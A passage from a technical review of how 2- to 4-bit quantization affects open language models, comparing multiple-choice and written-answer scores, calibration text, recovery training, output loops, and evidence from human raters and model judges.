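Two of Prejzner's 2-bit versions of Bielik did well on multiple-choice questions but drifted into other languages in their written answers. Rounding errors don't affect a multiple-choice result as long as the right option still scores highest, but a written answer has hundreds of tokens that can go wrong.

### Five models at 2 bits

In *Beyond 4 Bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on both multiple-choice and written answers. Their question-answering score averages seven tests, such as MMLU, where the tester only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Their generation score averages two tests where the model writes its answers, GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and HumanEval (164 small programming tasks in which the model's code has to run correctly).

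Two of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Llama 3.1 8B is here the version without chat training. The researchers compressed all five with YAQA, which uses a trellis as QTIP does but chooses the codes by their estimated effect on the whole model's next-token probabilities. It needs about 2.3 bits for each weight it quantizes. The table gives the best result for each score:

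| Model | Question answering, 16 bits | 2 bits | Retention | Generation, 16 bits | 2 bits | Retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-4-mini | 71.0 | 63.3 | 89% | 73.2 | 37.4 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 65.1 | 89% | 42.9 | 26.6 | 62% |
| OLMoE | 68.1 | 64.0 | 94% | 32.4 | 20.6 | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.0 | 63.7 | 90% | 75.7 | 49.0 | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.6 | 66.0 | 91% | 61.8 | 61.8 | 100% |

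A model that guesses scores about 29 percent on the seven question-answering tests, and subtracting this from both scores lowers retention to between 82 and 90 percent. That is still far above retention on the written tests in four of the five models. The gap could be due to subject as well as answer format, because both written tests are about math or code and most of the question-answering tests are not.

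Small models quantized to "2 bits" are also larger than the label suggests. Sukthanker and colleagues left the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, at 16 bits. In Phi-4-mini, which has only 3.8 billion weights, this table is so large that the whole model takes 2.31 GB, or 4.8 bits per weight, about as much as a Q4_K_M file. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B comes to 2.4 bits per weight.

SpinQuant and a similar method, QuaRot, lost only one to two points on question answering at 4 bits. At 2 bits they did no better than guessing and solved none of the written tasks. Sukthanker and colleagues attribute this to the grid of four permitted values. On rotated weights from Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary rounding in groups of 128 gave a squared error equal to 25 percent of the weights' squared size. The best possible choice of four values reduced the error to 11.8 percent, and a codebook for eight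 weights at a time reduced it to 8.0 percent with the same number of bits.

The grid cannot be the whole explanation, because further training can raise scores on the same kind of grid. EfficientQAT, a form of quantization-aware training, uses such a grid and reached 69.0 on question answering with Qwen3-30B-A3B, three points more than YAQA. With Llama it reached 62.4, which is 85 percent of the original model's score. Multiple-choice questions alone would have made this version of Llama seem usable, but it solved 6.6 percent of the GSM8K problems and wrote one correct program out of 164.

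### Calibration text and recovery

Each score in the table comes from the calibration text that worked best for that score. When the researchers calibrated on web pages alone, as is common, the generation score was 12.2 for Phi-4-mini and 9.6 for Llama, compared with 54.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Across the calibration mixtures they tried, question-answering scores varied by at most 7.4 points and generation scores by up to 26.7.

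Web pages contain few worked solutions. When Sukthanker and colleagues calibrated Phi-4-mini on math reasoning instead of web pages, its GSM8K score rose from 17.7 to 54.1 percent, while its question-answering score fell from 63.3 to 58.5 percent. The calibration text shared no run of 13 tokens with GSM8K, so the model had not seen the answers in advance. People who download a finished 2-bit file cannot choose the calibration text and often do not know what it was.

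The 100 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B comes from prompts that ask the model to continue a text, and with these the original solved fewer than half of the HumanEval tasks. With the chat format that the model expects, the original solved 92.7 percent of HumanEval and 91.1 percent of GSM8K, while the 2-bit version calibrated on web pages solved 75.0 and 58.0 percent. That version's retention over both tests was 72 percent with the chat format, compared with 87 percent with the plainer prompts. A chat user would therefore probably notice a loss even in this model.

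It still held up much better than the others, and nobody knows why. Its mixture-of-experts design does not explain the difference, because OLMoE has one too and kept only 64 percent. Sukthanker and colleagues also tried storing the router, which picks the experts for each token, in 2 bits, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Model size and how each developer trained its model may matter.

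To regain some of the lost quality, the researchers added a short training stage called recovery. They feed text to both the original and the 2-bit model and adjust the 2-bit model to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the original's. Only the codebook values change, and every group of weights keeps its code, so the file does not grow. For Phi-4-mini, recovery took about half the compute of a full quantization-aware training run, and comparing against a 4-bit copy of the original worked as well as comparing against the 16-bit one.

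Recovery improved written answers more than multiple-choice answers. In the version of Phi-4-mini calibrated on math, it raised GSM8K from 54.1 to 62.5 percent and HumanEval from 20.7 to 36.6, still far below the original model's 82 and 65. The best text for recovery depended on the calibration text. After calibration on math, a short recovery on web pages raised the generation score from 37.4 to 45.7, while one on more math raised it only to 42.3. After calibration on web pages, recovery on math gave the higher score, 24.0 against 18.9 for more web pages. Recovery seems to help most when its text covers what the calibration text left out.

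Recovery did little to improve instruction following. On IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check, the original Phi-4-mini met all the requirements in 69.7 percent of prompts. Its 2-bit versions did so in 37.9 to 44.5 percent, with or without recovery. Like the gains from quantization-aware training, the gains from recovery are weak evidence of how ordinary quantized files perform.

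### How small changes add up over an answer

*GGUF quantizations overview*, by the developer Artefact2 (last updated in February 2024), has a table showing how often quantized versions of Mistral 7B, an older model, would choose a different token from the original on Wikipedia text. The last column below, calculated from these figures, gives the chance that the two models would agree on 32 tokens in a row if disagreements were independent of one another.

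| Type | Bits per weight | Top token differs | Median KL divergence | KL divergence, worst 1% | 32 tokens the same |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q2_K | 3.00 | 14.9% | 0.059 | 1.034 | 0.6% |
| IQ3_M | 3.63 | 8.6% | 0.019 | 0.274 | 5.6% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.83 | 5.8% | 0.008 | 0.089 | 15% |
| Q6_K | 6.57 | 3.9% | 0.003 | 0.022 | 28% |

For Q2_K the calculation is 0.851 to the power of 32. On average the 2-bit file would first differ from the original after about seven tokens, and the 4-bit file after about seventeen. These figures are rough because disagreements probably come in clusters. Artefact2 also took the calibration text from Wikipedia, so the files may do worse on chat or code. The table also shows that Q2_K, with its small blocks, does not collapse as the 2-bit grids tested by Sukthanker and colleagues did.

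A quantized model can choose a different token from the original without making an error. Small changes in probability mostly flip the order of tokens that were nearly tied, such as "big" and "large", or two equally good ways to begin a sentence. Even the Q6_K file, which few users could distinguish from the original, would write the same 32 tokens only about a quarter of the time. The original would also choose different tokens from one run to the next with random sampling.

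Mistakes are more likely to come from the few positions where the quantized model is far off. The median KL divergence is about eight times as high for Q2_K as for Q4_K_M, but at the worst 1 percent of positions it is almost twelve times as high, at 1.034 compared with 0.089. If the original model gives one token a probability of 90 percent and a single rival the other 10 percent, a divergence of 1.034 corresponds to Q2_K giving the first token only 23 percent. A divergence of 0.089 corresponds to Q4_K_M giving it 73 percent, so it is still the most likely token. An answer of 300 tokens has about three of these worst positions. If the model gets a digit, a name or the word "not" wrong at one of them, it continues from a false statement, and an average over all positions hides this almost completely.

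Such mistakes lower the score more when a calculation has more steps that all have to be right. If the original model makes a mistake in 2 percent of steps and the quantized model in 10 percent, they score 98 and 90 percent on one-step questions. On eight-step problems they score 0.98⁸ = 85 percent and 0.9⁸ = 43 percent. The quantized model then retains 51 percent of the original's score instead of 92 percent, with the same error rate per step. Real models sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which makes the decline smaller, but agent tasks can have far more than eight steps.

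### Why results differ most at 3 bits

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, compared 76 quantized versions of ten models on up to 11 tests. They subtract the guessing score before they calculate retention, which makes their figures stricter than most. At 4 bits the models of 7 billion weights or more kept nearly all of their ability. At 3 bits the outcome depended on the method, the task and the size of the model. For Qwen3 models that they compressed with GPTQ, retention was:

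| Model | All tasks, 4 bits | All tasks, 3 bits | Common sense, 3 bits | Knowledge, 3 bits | Reasoning, 3 bits | All tasks, 2 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.8% | 30.6% | 55.3% | 15.5% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.7% | 44.2% | 70.2% | 39.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.4% | 72.4% | 85.2% | 66.3% | 65.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 81.2% | 89.5% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 2.2% |
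| Qwen3-14B | 98.1% | 87.9% | 93.7% | 83.6% | 86.4% | 8.4% |

All the common-sense tests are multiple choice, while the knowledge and reasoning groups each include one test with written answers. This difference in format fits the pattern in Sukthanker and colleagues' results, but the results are weaker evidence about the effect of answer format. Most of the reasoning tests are also multiple choice, so subject must account for part of the difference between the groups.

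The quantization method mattered as much as the size of the quantized model. Going from 4 to 3 bits, the median loss in retention was 43.7 percentage points for plain rounding, 12.7 for GPTQ, 10.8 for AWQ, which protects the weights with large inputs, and 5.9 for SpQR. SpQR keeps outliers in a separate list that takes up space, so part of its lead may come from a larger file.

To explain these differences, Zhou and colleagues treat the output of a layer in the original model as a signal and the change that quantization makes to it as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is 10 × log₁₀(signal energy / noise energy), so at 10 decibels the noise has a tenth of the signal's energy. For a single layer with undisturbed inputs, the ratio splits exactly into three terms, M + S − N:

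- M compares the size of the weights with the size of their rounding errors.
- S measures how strongly the inputs from a given task act on the original weights.
- N measures how strongly those same inputs act on the rounding errors.

For the eight invented weights from the first section, the squares add up to 0.1331, and the squared errors add up to 0.0127 at 2 bits and 0.0015 at 3. M is therefore 10.2 decibels at 2 bits and 19.5 at 3. Fewer bits lower the ratio mainly by lowering M. M does not depend on the task, because the weights and their errors stay the same whatever the user asks. Math problems nevertheless had the lowest ratio of the three kinds of text that Zhou and colleagues compared, mainly because N was higher. The inputs that arise in a calculation align with the rounding errors more than those in ordinary prose do. This may be why calibration on math helps, since the method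 can use those inputs to determine which errors to avoid.

Errors then pass from layer to layer. Zhou and colleagues approximate the noise after each layer, as a share of the signal, with R(next) = G × R + Q, where R is the incoming noise, Q is the noise the layer adds, and G is the factor by which the layer multiplies the incoming noise. If each of 36 layers adds 1 percent noise, the final noise is about 10 percent of the signal when G is 0.9, 36 percent when G is 1, and about 300 percent when G is 1.1. In the smaller Qwen3 models, G stayed above 1 through much of the middle of the network. In the larger ones, G was mostly 1 or slightly below, and each layer added less noise.

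The model version with the higher signal-to-noise ratio also had the higher retention in 98 percent of pairs that differed only in bits and in 87 to 89 percent of pairs that differed in method. For models of different sizes, agreement was 88 to 89 percent when the researchers measured the ratio on a typical channel (one of the numbers in a layer's output), but 48 percent, no better than chance, when they added up the energy of all channels. They chose the typical channel after seeing these results, so the agreement across sizes is weaker evidence than it appears.

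All the figures in the last column of the table come from GPTQ, which was already weak at 2 bits in other tests. They suggest that larger models do no better at 2 bits, but stronger methods give different results.

### From 2 to 3 bits in half-bit steps

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Any-Rate*, built a format that stores one file and lets the user read it at several precisions. It divides the codes into layers called planes. The first plane holds one bit for every weight. In each further plane, a group of eight weights may use only 16 of the 256 possible bit patterns, so four bits are enough for all eight weights, and each plane costs half a bit per weight. A device reads as many planes as its memory allows. The lookup table that turns the codes back into weights adds up to 0.4 bits per weight for the smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-3B, which is a version without chat training.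 Its scores show how quickly writing deteriorates below 4 bits:

| Nominal bits | GSM8K (written math) | TriviaQA (written facts) | HellaSwag (multiple choice) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 3.9% | 18.0% | 58.8% |
| 2.5 | 24.6% | 30.8% | 66.3% |
| 3 | 49.6% | 39.0% | 69.6% |
| 3.5 | 62.0% | 44.5% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 69.1% | 46.8% | 71.7% |
| 16 | 75.5% | 50.3% | 73.6% |

Between 2 and 3 bits, the model gained 46 points on math and 11 on HellaSwag, which only requires ranking four endings for a short scene. The competing formats Lee and colleagues tested scored between 35 and 46 percent on GSM8K at 3 bits and less than 3 percent at 2 bits. Half a bit can therefore determine whether a small model can do arithmetic at all, while barely changing its multiple-choice score.

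Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 3 4B, both chat models, fell almost as steeply on GSM8K, from about 77 percent to 6.1 and 8.1 percent at 2 bits. Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, still solved 64.1 percent, compared with 89.8 for the original, but it solved only 2.1 percent when quantized to 2 bits with GPTQ. A larger model can thus keep much of its ability at 2 bits if the method is good enough, although Phi-4 also comes from a different developer, so size is not the only difference. Lee and colleagues calibrated every method on web pages, and Sukthanker and colleagues' results suggest that calibrating on math text would have made the fall less steep.

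### Loops, unfinished answers and unreadable answers

Lee and colleagues also print some of the answers. In one GSM8K problem, a man earns $6,000 a month, spends a quarter on rent and a third on fuel, donates half of the rest to charity, and gives $200 to his daughter and $700 to his wife, which leaves him $350. Phi-4 at 2 bits answered correctly in the Any-Rate format. In another format, it left out the donation and arrived at $1,600. In a third, it treated the whole remainder as the donation, then wrote a long subtraction ending in $100, which does not follow from the numbers. In a fourth, it made no mistakes until the final subtraction, where it repeated "- 200" and never finished.

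Short factual answers went wrong in other ways. When asked who jumped from space, Phi-4 at 2 bits cut off Felix Baumgartner's name in one format, writing only "Felix Baum". When asked who captained the first European ship around the tip of Africa, it named Vasco da Gama instead of Bartolomeu Dias in two formats. A reader would notice the cut-off name but could easily believe the wrong explorer, because the sentence is fluent and the mistake is common.

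Loops are a particular problem for models that reason at length before answering. Sukthanker and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 262 hard competition problems, with the model always choosing the most likely next token and limited to 8,192 tokens per answer. Their 2-bit version, made with VPTQ, used 2.09 bits per quantized weight.

| Version | Correct | Repeated four-token sequences | Answers that hit the limit | Correct with repetition penalty |
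|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 bits | 72.1% | 39% | 27% | 77.1% |
| 4 bits | 67.6% | 41% | 32% | 72.1% |
| 2 bits | 40.5% | 67% | 54% | 63.4% |

More than half of the 2-bit model's answers hit the length limit, and the model kept 56 percent of the original's score. VPTQ versions of the same model kept up to 89 percent of the generation score on GSM8K and HumanEval, where answers are much shorter. The original also hits the limit in a quarter of cases, so quantization worsened an existing weakness.

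A repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the text, reduced the gap from 31.6 to 13.7 points. It is one of the few remedies that users can easily apply, since most programs that run open models have such a setting. The original model also improved by five points, so a fair comparison has to use the penalty for both models. A penalty on hesitation words such as "Wait" helped the 2-bit model less, raising its score to 52.7 percent at best. Always choosing the most likely token probably makes loops worse, because there is no randomness to break them, so people who use sampling may see fewer loops.

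Some answers are unusable only because of their form. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used 500 MMLU questions to try out a system for running safety tests inside secure hardware. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had to write down its choice, scored 51.4 percent. It scored 57.4 percent when answers that the program could not read were excluded, so about one answer in ten was unreadable. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with quantization, since 16-bit chat models also sometimes write a sentence when asked for a single letter. Unreadable answers are likely to be more common with 2-bit models, which follow instructions less reliably. Tests that take the model's choice from its probabilities do not detect these failures.

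## Ratings by people and by model judges

GSM8K and MMLU scores show whether a quantized model still finds the right answer, but most chat answers have no single right version, so a person or another model has to judge them. Almost no published studies seem to have had people compare a chat model's answers at 2 or 3 bits with the original model's. People have rated answers at 4 and 8 bits, and one study compared 2- and 3-bit output with the work of human coders. Most other comparisons used a second language model as the judge.

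### The blind vote of 2024

Users of llama.cpp tried to collect human ratings. In March 2024, the llama.cpp developers posted a notice on the project's front page inviting visitors to a blind test, in which they would pick the quantization type that gave better responses with all other settings the same. Artefact2, who had also measured the quantized versions of Mistral 7B, organized the test. In an overview of the formats, Artefact2 writes that human data is being collected but gives no tally. Until there are results, Artefact2 recommends using the largest file that fits on the graphics card, or switching to a model with more weights if a Q4_K_S file fits comfortably.

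Formal studies are lacking partly because developers and hobbyists worked out the formats in online discussions, mostly using perplexity to measure quality. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (Borgersen, 2025) quotes Iwan Kawrakow, who developed the K types and the importance matrix, as saying that there are no papers on them because he doesn't like writing papers.

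### How many votes a comparison needs

In pairwise voting, a version's win share *p* is the fraction of decisive votes it wins. With *n* independent votes, the standard error of *p* is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For two evenly matched versions, the interval is 11 points either way with 80 votes and 7.7 points with 160, so a version that wins 55 percent of 160 votes could easily be the worse one.

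The number of votes needed for a reliable verdict depends mostly on how close the versions are. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win share *p* at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True win share of the better version | Decisive votes needed |
|---:|---:|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

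A win share of 55 percent corresponds to a lead of only 0.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. If raters call a fifth of the pairs equal, 780 decisive votes require about 980 comparisons. Adding raters helps less than adding prompts. Ten people who vote on the same 20 pairs produce 200 votes, but if one of the 40 answers is unusually good, all ten will probably vote for it.

A win share also measures how often raters prefer one answer, not by how much. Suppose a 2-bit version writes as well as the original 95 times in 100 and gets stuck in a loop the other five times. It wins half of the 95 and none of the five, for a win share of 47.5 percent, and raters would need to make about 3,100 decisive comparisons to detect the problem. Counting loops in 300 answers would turn up about 15. A minor but frequent flaw can lower the win share much more. If a quantized version uses a slightly clumsy phrase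 in four answers out of ten, and raters always prefer the original in those four and are split on the rest, it wins only 30 percent of the votes, although none of its answers is wrong.

### Native speakers and 4-bit answers

The most detailed study with human raters covers 4 and 8 bits. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) tested three smaller models and Command R+, a model with 103 billion weights from their own company, Cohere. Human raters compared answers in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, using two sets of 150 prompts per language. One was an in-house set, translated from English by human translators and meant to be harder than public benchmarks. The other consisted of open-ended requests.

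The company paid native-level speakers by the hour to rate answers. Each rater saw a prompt with two answers in random order, one from the original model and one from a quantized version. They scored both answers on a five-point scale and then stated a weak or strong preference. The instructions discouraged ties, and the win rates count only the preferences.

Quantizing Command R+ to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered its average score on automatic tests by 0.3 percent in French and 1.7 percent in Japanese. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, translation, and whether the model answers in the right language. Human raters reported much larger losses, 16.6 percent in French and 16.0 percent in Japanese.

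The percentage losses from automatic tests and human ratings are hard to compare. For the automatic tests, Marchisio and colleagues divide the difference between the two scores by the original's score. If they did the same with win rates and there were no ties, a loss of 16.6 percent means that French raters preferred the original in about 55 of 100 pairs and the 4-bit version in 45. If they measured the loss against an even split, the result would be about 58 to 42. Both gaps are much smaller than "16.6 percent worse" suggests. With 150 pairs, the margin of error is 8 points either way, so a 55 to 45 split would be within the range of chance and a 58 to 42 split just outside it. The French and Japanese results are nearly identical, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the study doesn't establish that the loss people notice is ten or fifty times what tests find.

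People probably noticed something the tests missed, because none of these tests measures how natural an answer sounds. If readers can tell a 4-bit version of a very large model from the original, they should notice a larger difference at 2 bits, where scores for written answers on GSM8K drop much further, though nobody has measured how much larger it is.

### Counselors and subject lines

In some studies, a version of a model with fewer bits did better than one with more. Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, had eleven models write subject lines of at most six words for 23 German emails to a counseling service. Experienced counselors made up the emails because real ones are confidential. Five counselors and four OpenAI models then rated all 253 subject lines as good, fair or poor, without knowing which model had written each one. For a worried parent's email about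 self-harm, "Problem with child" counts as poor, and a line that names both the self-harm and the worry counts as good.

The study included both 4-bit and 8-bit versions of four of the models, but not the 16-bit originals. The percentages in the table combine the counselors' ratings with those of the four model judges.

| Model | Rated good, 4 bits | Subject lines | Rated good, 8 bits | Subject lines |
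|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 16 | 8% | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned for German | 5% | 12 | 27% | 9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36% | 13 | 21% | 9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned for German | 39% | 11 | 54% | 17 |

Two of the four models did better at 4 bits and two at 8 bits, the split expected by chance. There are few subject lines because the nine raters disagreed so much at first that Steigerwald and Albrecht kept only the lines on which at least six raters agreed, which removed 116 of the 253. For Llama 3.1 8B, 15 percent of 16 lines is a little over two and 8 percent of 14 is about one, so the 4-bit version's lead is roughly one line. For the German Mixtral, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 19 points if each line counts as one observation.

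The filter also left each version with a different set of emails. The German Mixtral kept 17 of its 23 lines at 8 bits and 11 at 4 bits, so one version may have been left with easier emails. The study's numbers do not show that quantization had any effect, although Steigerwald and Albrecht call its effects inconsistent and specific to each model.

### Checking 2- and 3-bit output against human coders

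*Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye, 2026) provides the closest thing to direct human evidence at 2 and 3 bits. The study used 82 interviews about privacy, each 8,000 to 13,000 words long. Two researchers marked the themes in every transcript by hand and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The original 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B then analyzed the same transcripts, and the researchers added the findings they both accepted to their own list. This combined list was the standard for judging the quantized versions.

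The versions had to list themes with supporting quotations and count how often each theme came up. One measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's themes that are correct with the share of the standard's themes that it found. It runs from 0 to 1. Another is the share of statements that the transcript doesn't support. Adeseye and colleagues also tried a checking procedure in which the model reads its own results again and deletes whatever it can't find in the transcript. The table gives the results for the 49 interviewees who knew little about privacy:

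| Version | Bits in the name | F1 | Unsupported statements | F1 after checking | Unsupported after checking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 16 | 0.65 | 22% | 0.82 | 9% |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.77 | 12% |
| HQQ | 3 | 0.37 | 40% | 0.58 | 22% |
| AWQ | 3 | 0.33 | 43% | 0.53 | 26% |
| SpQR | 2 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.45 | 30% |
| Q2_K | 2 | 0.22 | 54% | 0.40 | 34% |

The model kept 89 percent of the original's F1 score at 4 bits, 51 to 57 percent at 3 bits, and about a third at 2 bits. More than half of what the Q2_K version wrote had no basis in the interview. Its answers also varied more when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. For the less expert interviewees, they had an average similarity of 0.17, compared with 0.68 for the original's. Adeseye and colleagues considered many of the low-bit results unusable without the checking step. With checking, the 4-bit version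 did better than the unchecked original, but the original still did better when both were checked. Each round of checking added about 17 seconds to the 35 to 42 seconds the analysis took.

The order of the versions is plausible, but the exact figures deserve caution. Adeseye and colleagues report separate results for the 33 interviewees with more expertise. In all eleven versions of the model, the share of unsupported statements is exactly 20 points lower for this group before checking and exactly 8 points lower after it. Separate measurements on two groups of interviews would be very unlikely to produce such uniform differences. The standard also somewhat favors the original model, because some of the standard's themes came from that model's output.

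The task is also hard for a small model, which must handle long transcripts, exact quotations, counting and a strict output format all at once. Someone who uses the same file to get a recipe may be much happier with it.

### What model judges found

A model judge is useful only if its ratings resemble those of people. In the counseling study, the four models' ratings correlated with the counselors' at 0.69 on average, the same as the counselors' ratings with one another. The models agreed more with one another, at 0.78. All three figures are probably too high, because Steigerwald and Albrecht had already discarded the subject lines that caused the most disagreement. Marchisio and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same pairs of answers as their human raters. For hard prompts, they report a loss of 25.9 percent according to GPT-4 and 10.5 percent according to people, so a model judge is not necessarily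 more lenient than a human one.

**Llama 3.3 70B and the language of the calibration text.** Marchisio and colleagues calibrated their GPTQ versions on English text only, which could be one reason for the losses in French and Japanese. Borgersen tested this idea on llama.cpp's formats at 4, 3 and 2 bits. He made one importance matrix for Llama 3.3 70B from each of three calibration languages, English, Norwegian and Malayalam. He then gave each version 2,000 multiple-choice and 2,000 free-form questions from the MixEval benchmark, in English and in Norwegian. The original Llama 3.3 70B judged the free-form answers. The smallest files, in the Q2_K_S format, use about 2.8 bits per weight.

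Multiple-choice accuracy fell slightly with each step down to 2 bits, and the language of the calibration text made no clear difference. On the free-form questions, two of the twelve comparisons had p-values below 0.05. Both involved 2-bit versions calibrated on another language and answering in English. If none of the twelve differences were real, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 and a 12 percent chance of two or more. Borgersen therefore divided the significance threshold by twelve, and neither result remained significant.

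The study is limited as evidence about answer quality because the model had to give its multiple-choice answers as a single token from a permitted list, which hides failures to follow the format, as Borgersen himself notes. The judge was also the original version of the model under test, so errors the two share are easy to miss.

**CherryQ.** In the best-known case of a 3-bit model matching its original, the model had received further training. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) starts from the finding that a few weights matter far more than the rest. Rounding that changes a weight by Δ raises the model's error on its training text by about ½HΔ², where H measures how sharply the error curves around that weight. In a sample of weights from Llama 2 7B, 99 percent had an H below 0.1, and a few had an H between 5 and 30.

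CherryQ keeps the most sensitive 1/256 of the weights in 16 bits, rounds the others, and then trains the model further. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so training gets no signal about which way to move it. CherryQ uses the standard workaround of keeping a hidden high-precision copy of every weight, computing the model's error with the rounded weights, and applying the correction to the hidden copy. When the other weights are rounded to 3 bits, the model takes an average of 3.17 bits per weight.

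Cui and Wang tested 3-bit versions of Vicuna 1.5, a chat model with 7 or 13 billion weights. GPT-4 compared each version's answers to 80 questions with the original model's. It saw each pair in both orders, because judges can favor whichever answer comes first, which made 160 trials per model. The 3-bit version won slightly more often than it lost, but Cui and Wang do not believe that it is better. They conclude that GPT-4 could hardly tell the two apart.

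Even that conclusion is stronger than 160 trials allow. The second trial on each question uses the same two answers as the first, so the effective number of votes is between 80 and 160, and the margin of error is between 8 and 11 points. Excluding ties would widen it. An even result would therefore be compatible with a true win share of 42 percent for the 3-bit version. Cui and Wang also ran MMLU, where the 3-bit versions lost 3.0 points at 7 billion weights (from 49.9 to 46.9 percent) and 2.4 points at 13 billion. With about 14,000 questions, differences of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4's verdicts on 80 chat questions didn't show this loss of knowledge.

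**QUASAR.** A newer method shows how far further training can take a model at 2 and 3 bits. In Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026), in *QUASAR*, the starting point is that ordinary quantization-aware training sets the permitted values by the smallest and largest weight in each group, which is rarely the best choice. QUASAR looks for better values at every training step:

1. Narrow the range of the group to between 30 and 100 percent of its full width, in steps of 5 points, and assign codes for each width.
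2. For each assignment, calculate the scale and offset that give the smallest squared error, with more weight on the errors that affect the model's output most.
3. Keep the width with the smallest error.

Plain 2-bit rounding gave the eight invented weights a total squared error of 0.0127. At 70 percent of the full width, with all weights equally important, the best scale is 0.1105 and the best offset is −0.152. The permitted values are then about −0.15, −0.04, 0.07 and 0.18, and the error falls by about a quarter, to 0.0095.

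During training, the quantized model learns to imitate the original's next-token probabilities. Counathe and colleagues then ran eight tests of reasoning, coding and long documents on a version of Qwen3 4B that reasons before answering, and six of them on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives the averages:

| Version | Qwen3 4B | Retention | Llama 3.1 8B | Retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, 16 bits | 68.4 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
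| 3 bits, QUASAR | 59.5 | 87% | 37.9 | 91% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 54.1 | 79% | 34.6 | 83% |
| 2 bits, QUASAR | 34.8 | 51% | 25.9 | 62% |
| 2 bits, next-best training method | 21.5 | 31% | 23.7 | 57% |
| 2 bits, GPTQ | 1.8 | 3% | 2.3 | 6% |

QUASAR had the highest average of all methods at 2 and 3 bits, but it scored below both original models. At 2 bits, both of its models ranked the same token first as their originals at 92 percent of positions. Yet the quantized Qwen3 solved only 14.4 percent of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the original solved 77.9 percent. On MATH-500, an easier set, it solved 77.4 percent and the original 98.2 percent. A judge who saw only answers to easy questions would therefore get a much better impression of this model than one who saw its answers to hard ones. This is another reason for caution about CherryQ's draw, which is based on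 80 general chat questions.

### Why a quantized version can be rated higher

Chance explains most of the surprising results, in which a model is rated higher at the lower precision, because most of the samples are small. If precision made no difference, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one of four models came out ahead at the lower precision. Readers also hear more about these reversals than about the expected result, which is less interesting.

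Sampling adds more chance to the ratings, because a model can write both a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. For the Quesma blog, Migdał first had each quantized version of Qwen3.6 27B draw one pelican on a bicycle. The differences looked to him more like the effect of a random seed than of quantization, and the pelican at the top of his article came from a 2-bit file. He then repeated the test with five drawings per version, which is a better design but still a small one. It allows 25 pairwise comparisons between two versions, but a single lucky drawing appears in five of them.

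Setting the temperature to 0 makes each model repeat its answer exactly if given the same prompt again, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. A 2-bit version's answer still diverges from the original model's within a few tokens, and which model gives the better answer to a given prompt is partly luck.

Differences in the set-up can be larger than the effect of the bits. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *LLM-based Affective Text Generation Quality Based on Different Quantization Values*, had five models write short texts that express an emotion such as joy or guilt. GPT-4o rated the texts on five-point scales, and a separate program tried to recognize the intended emotion. No people took part in the rating. Llama 2 70B did better on fluency at 8 bits than at 32:

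| Bits per weight | Fluency | Coherence | Emotion recognized (F1) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.74 |

Meta published this model's weights in 16 bits. A 32-bit copy contains the same numbers with zeros added, so its text should be just as good. But its fluency score was 0.6 points lower, six times the difference between 8 and 16 bits. Something other than the stored precision must have caused this, perhaps the software or random sampling during generation. The 8-bit version's apparent lead over the 32-bit version is therefore meaningless. The Mistral 7B texts scored 4.6 for fluency at all three precisions.

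In the same table, fluency stayed about the same from 16 to 8 bits, but the program recognized the intended emotion less often. A judge could therefore be misled by style and overlook that a text doesn't do what the user asked. Judges who prefer long answers pose a related problem at low precision, because 2-bit models repeat themselves more and so tend to write more. The extra text can raise their ratings if the judge takes it for thoroughness, or lower them if the judge doesn't.

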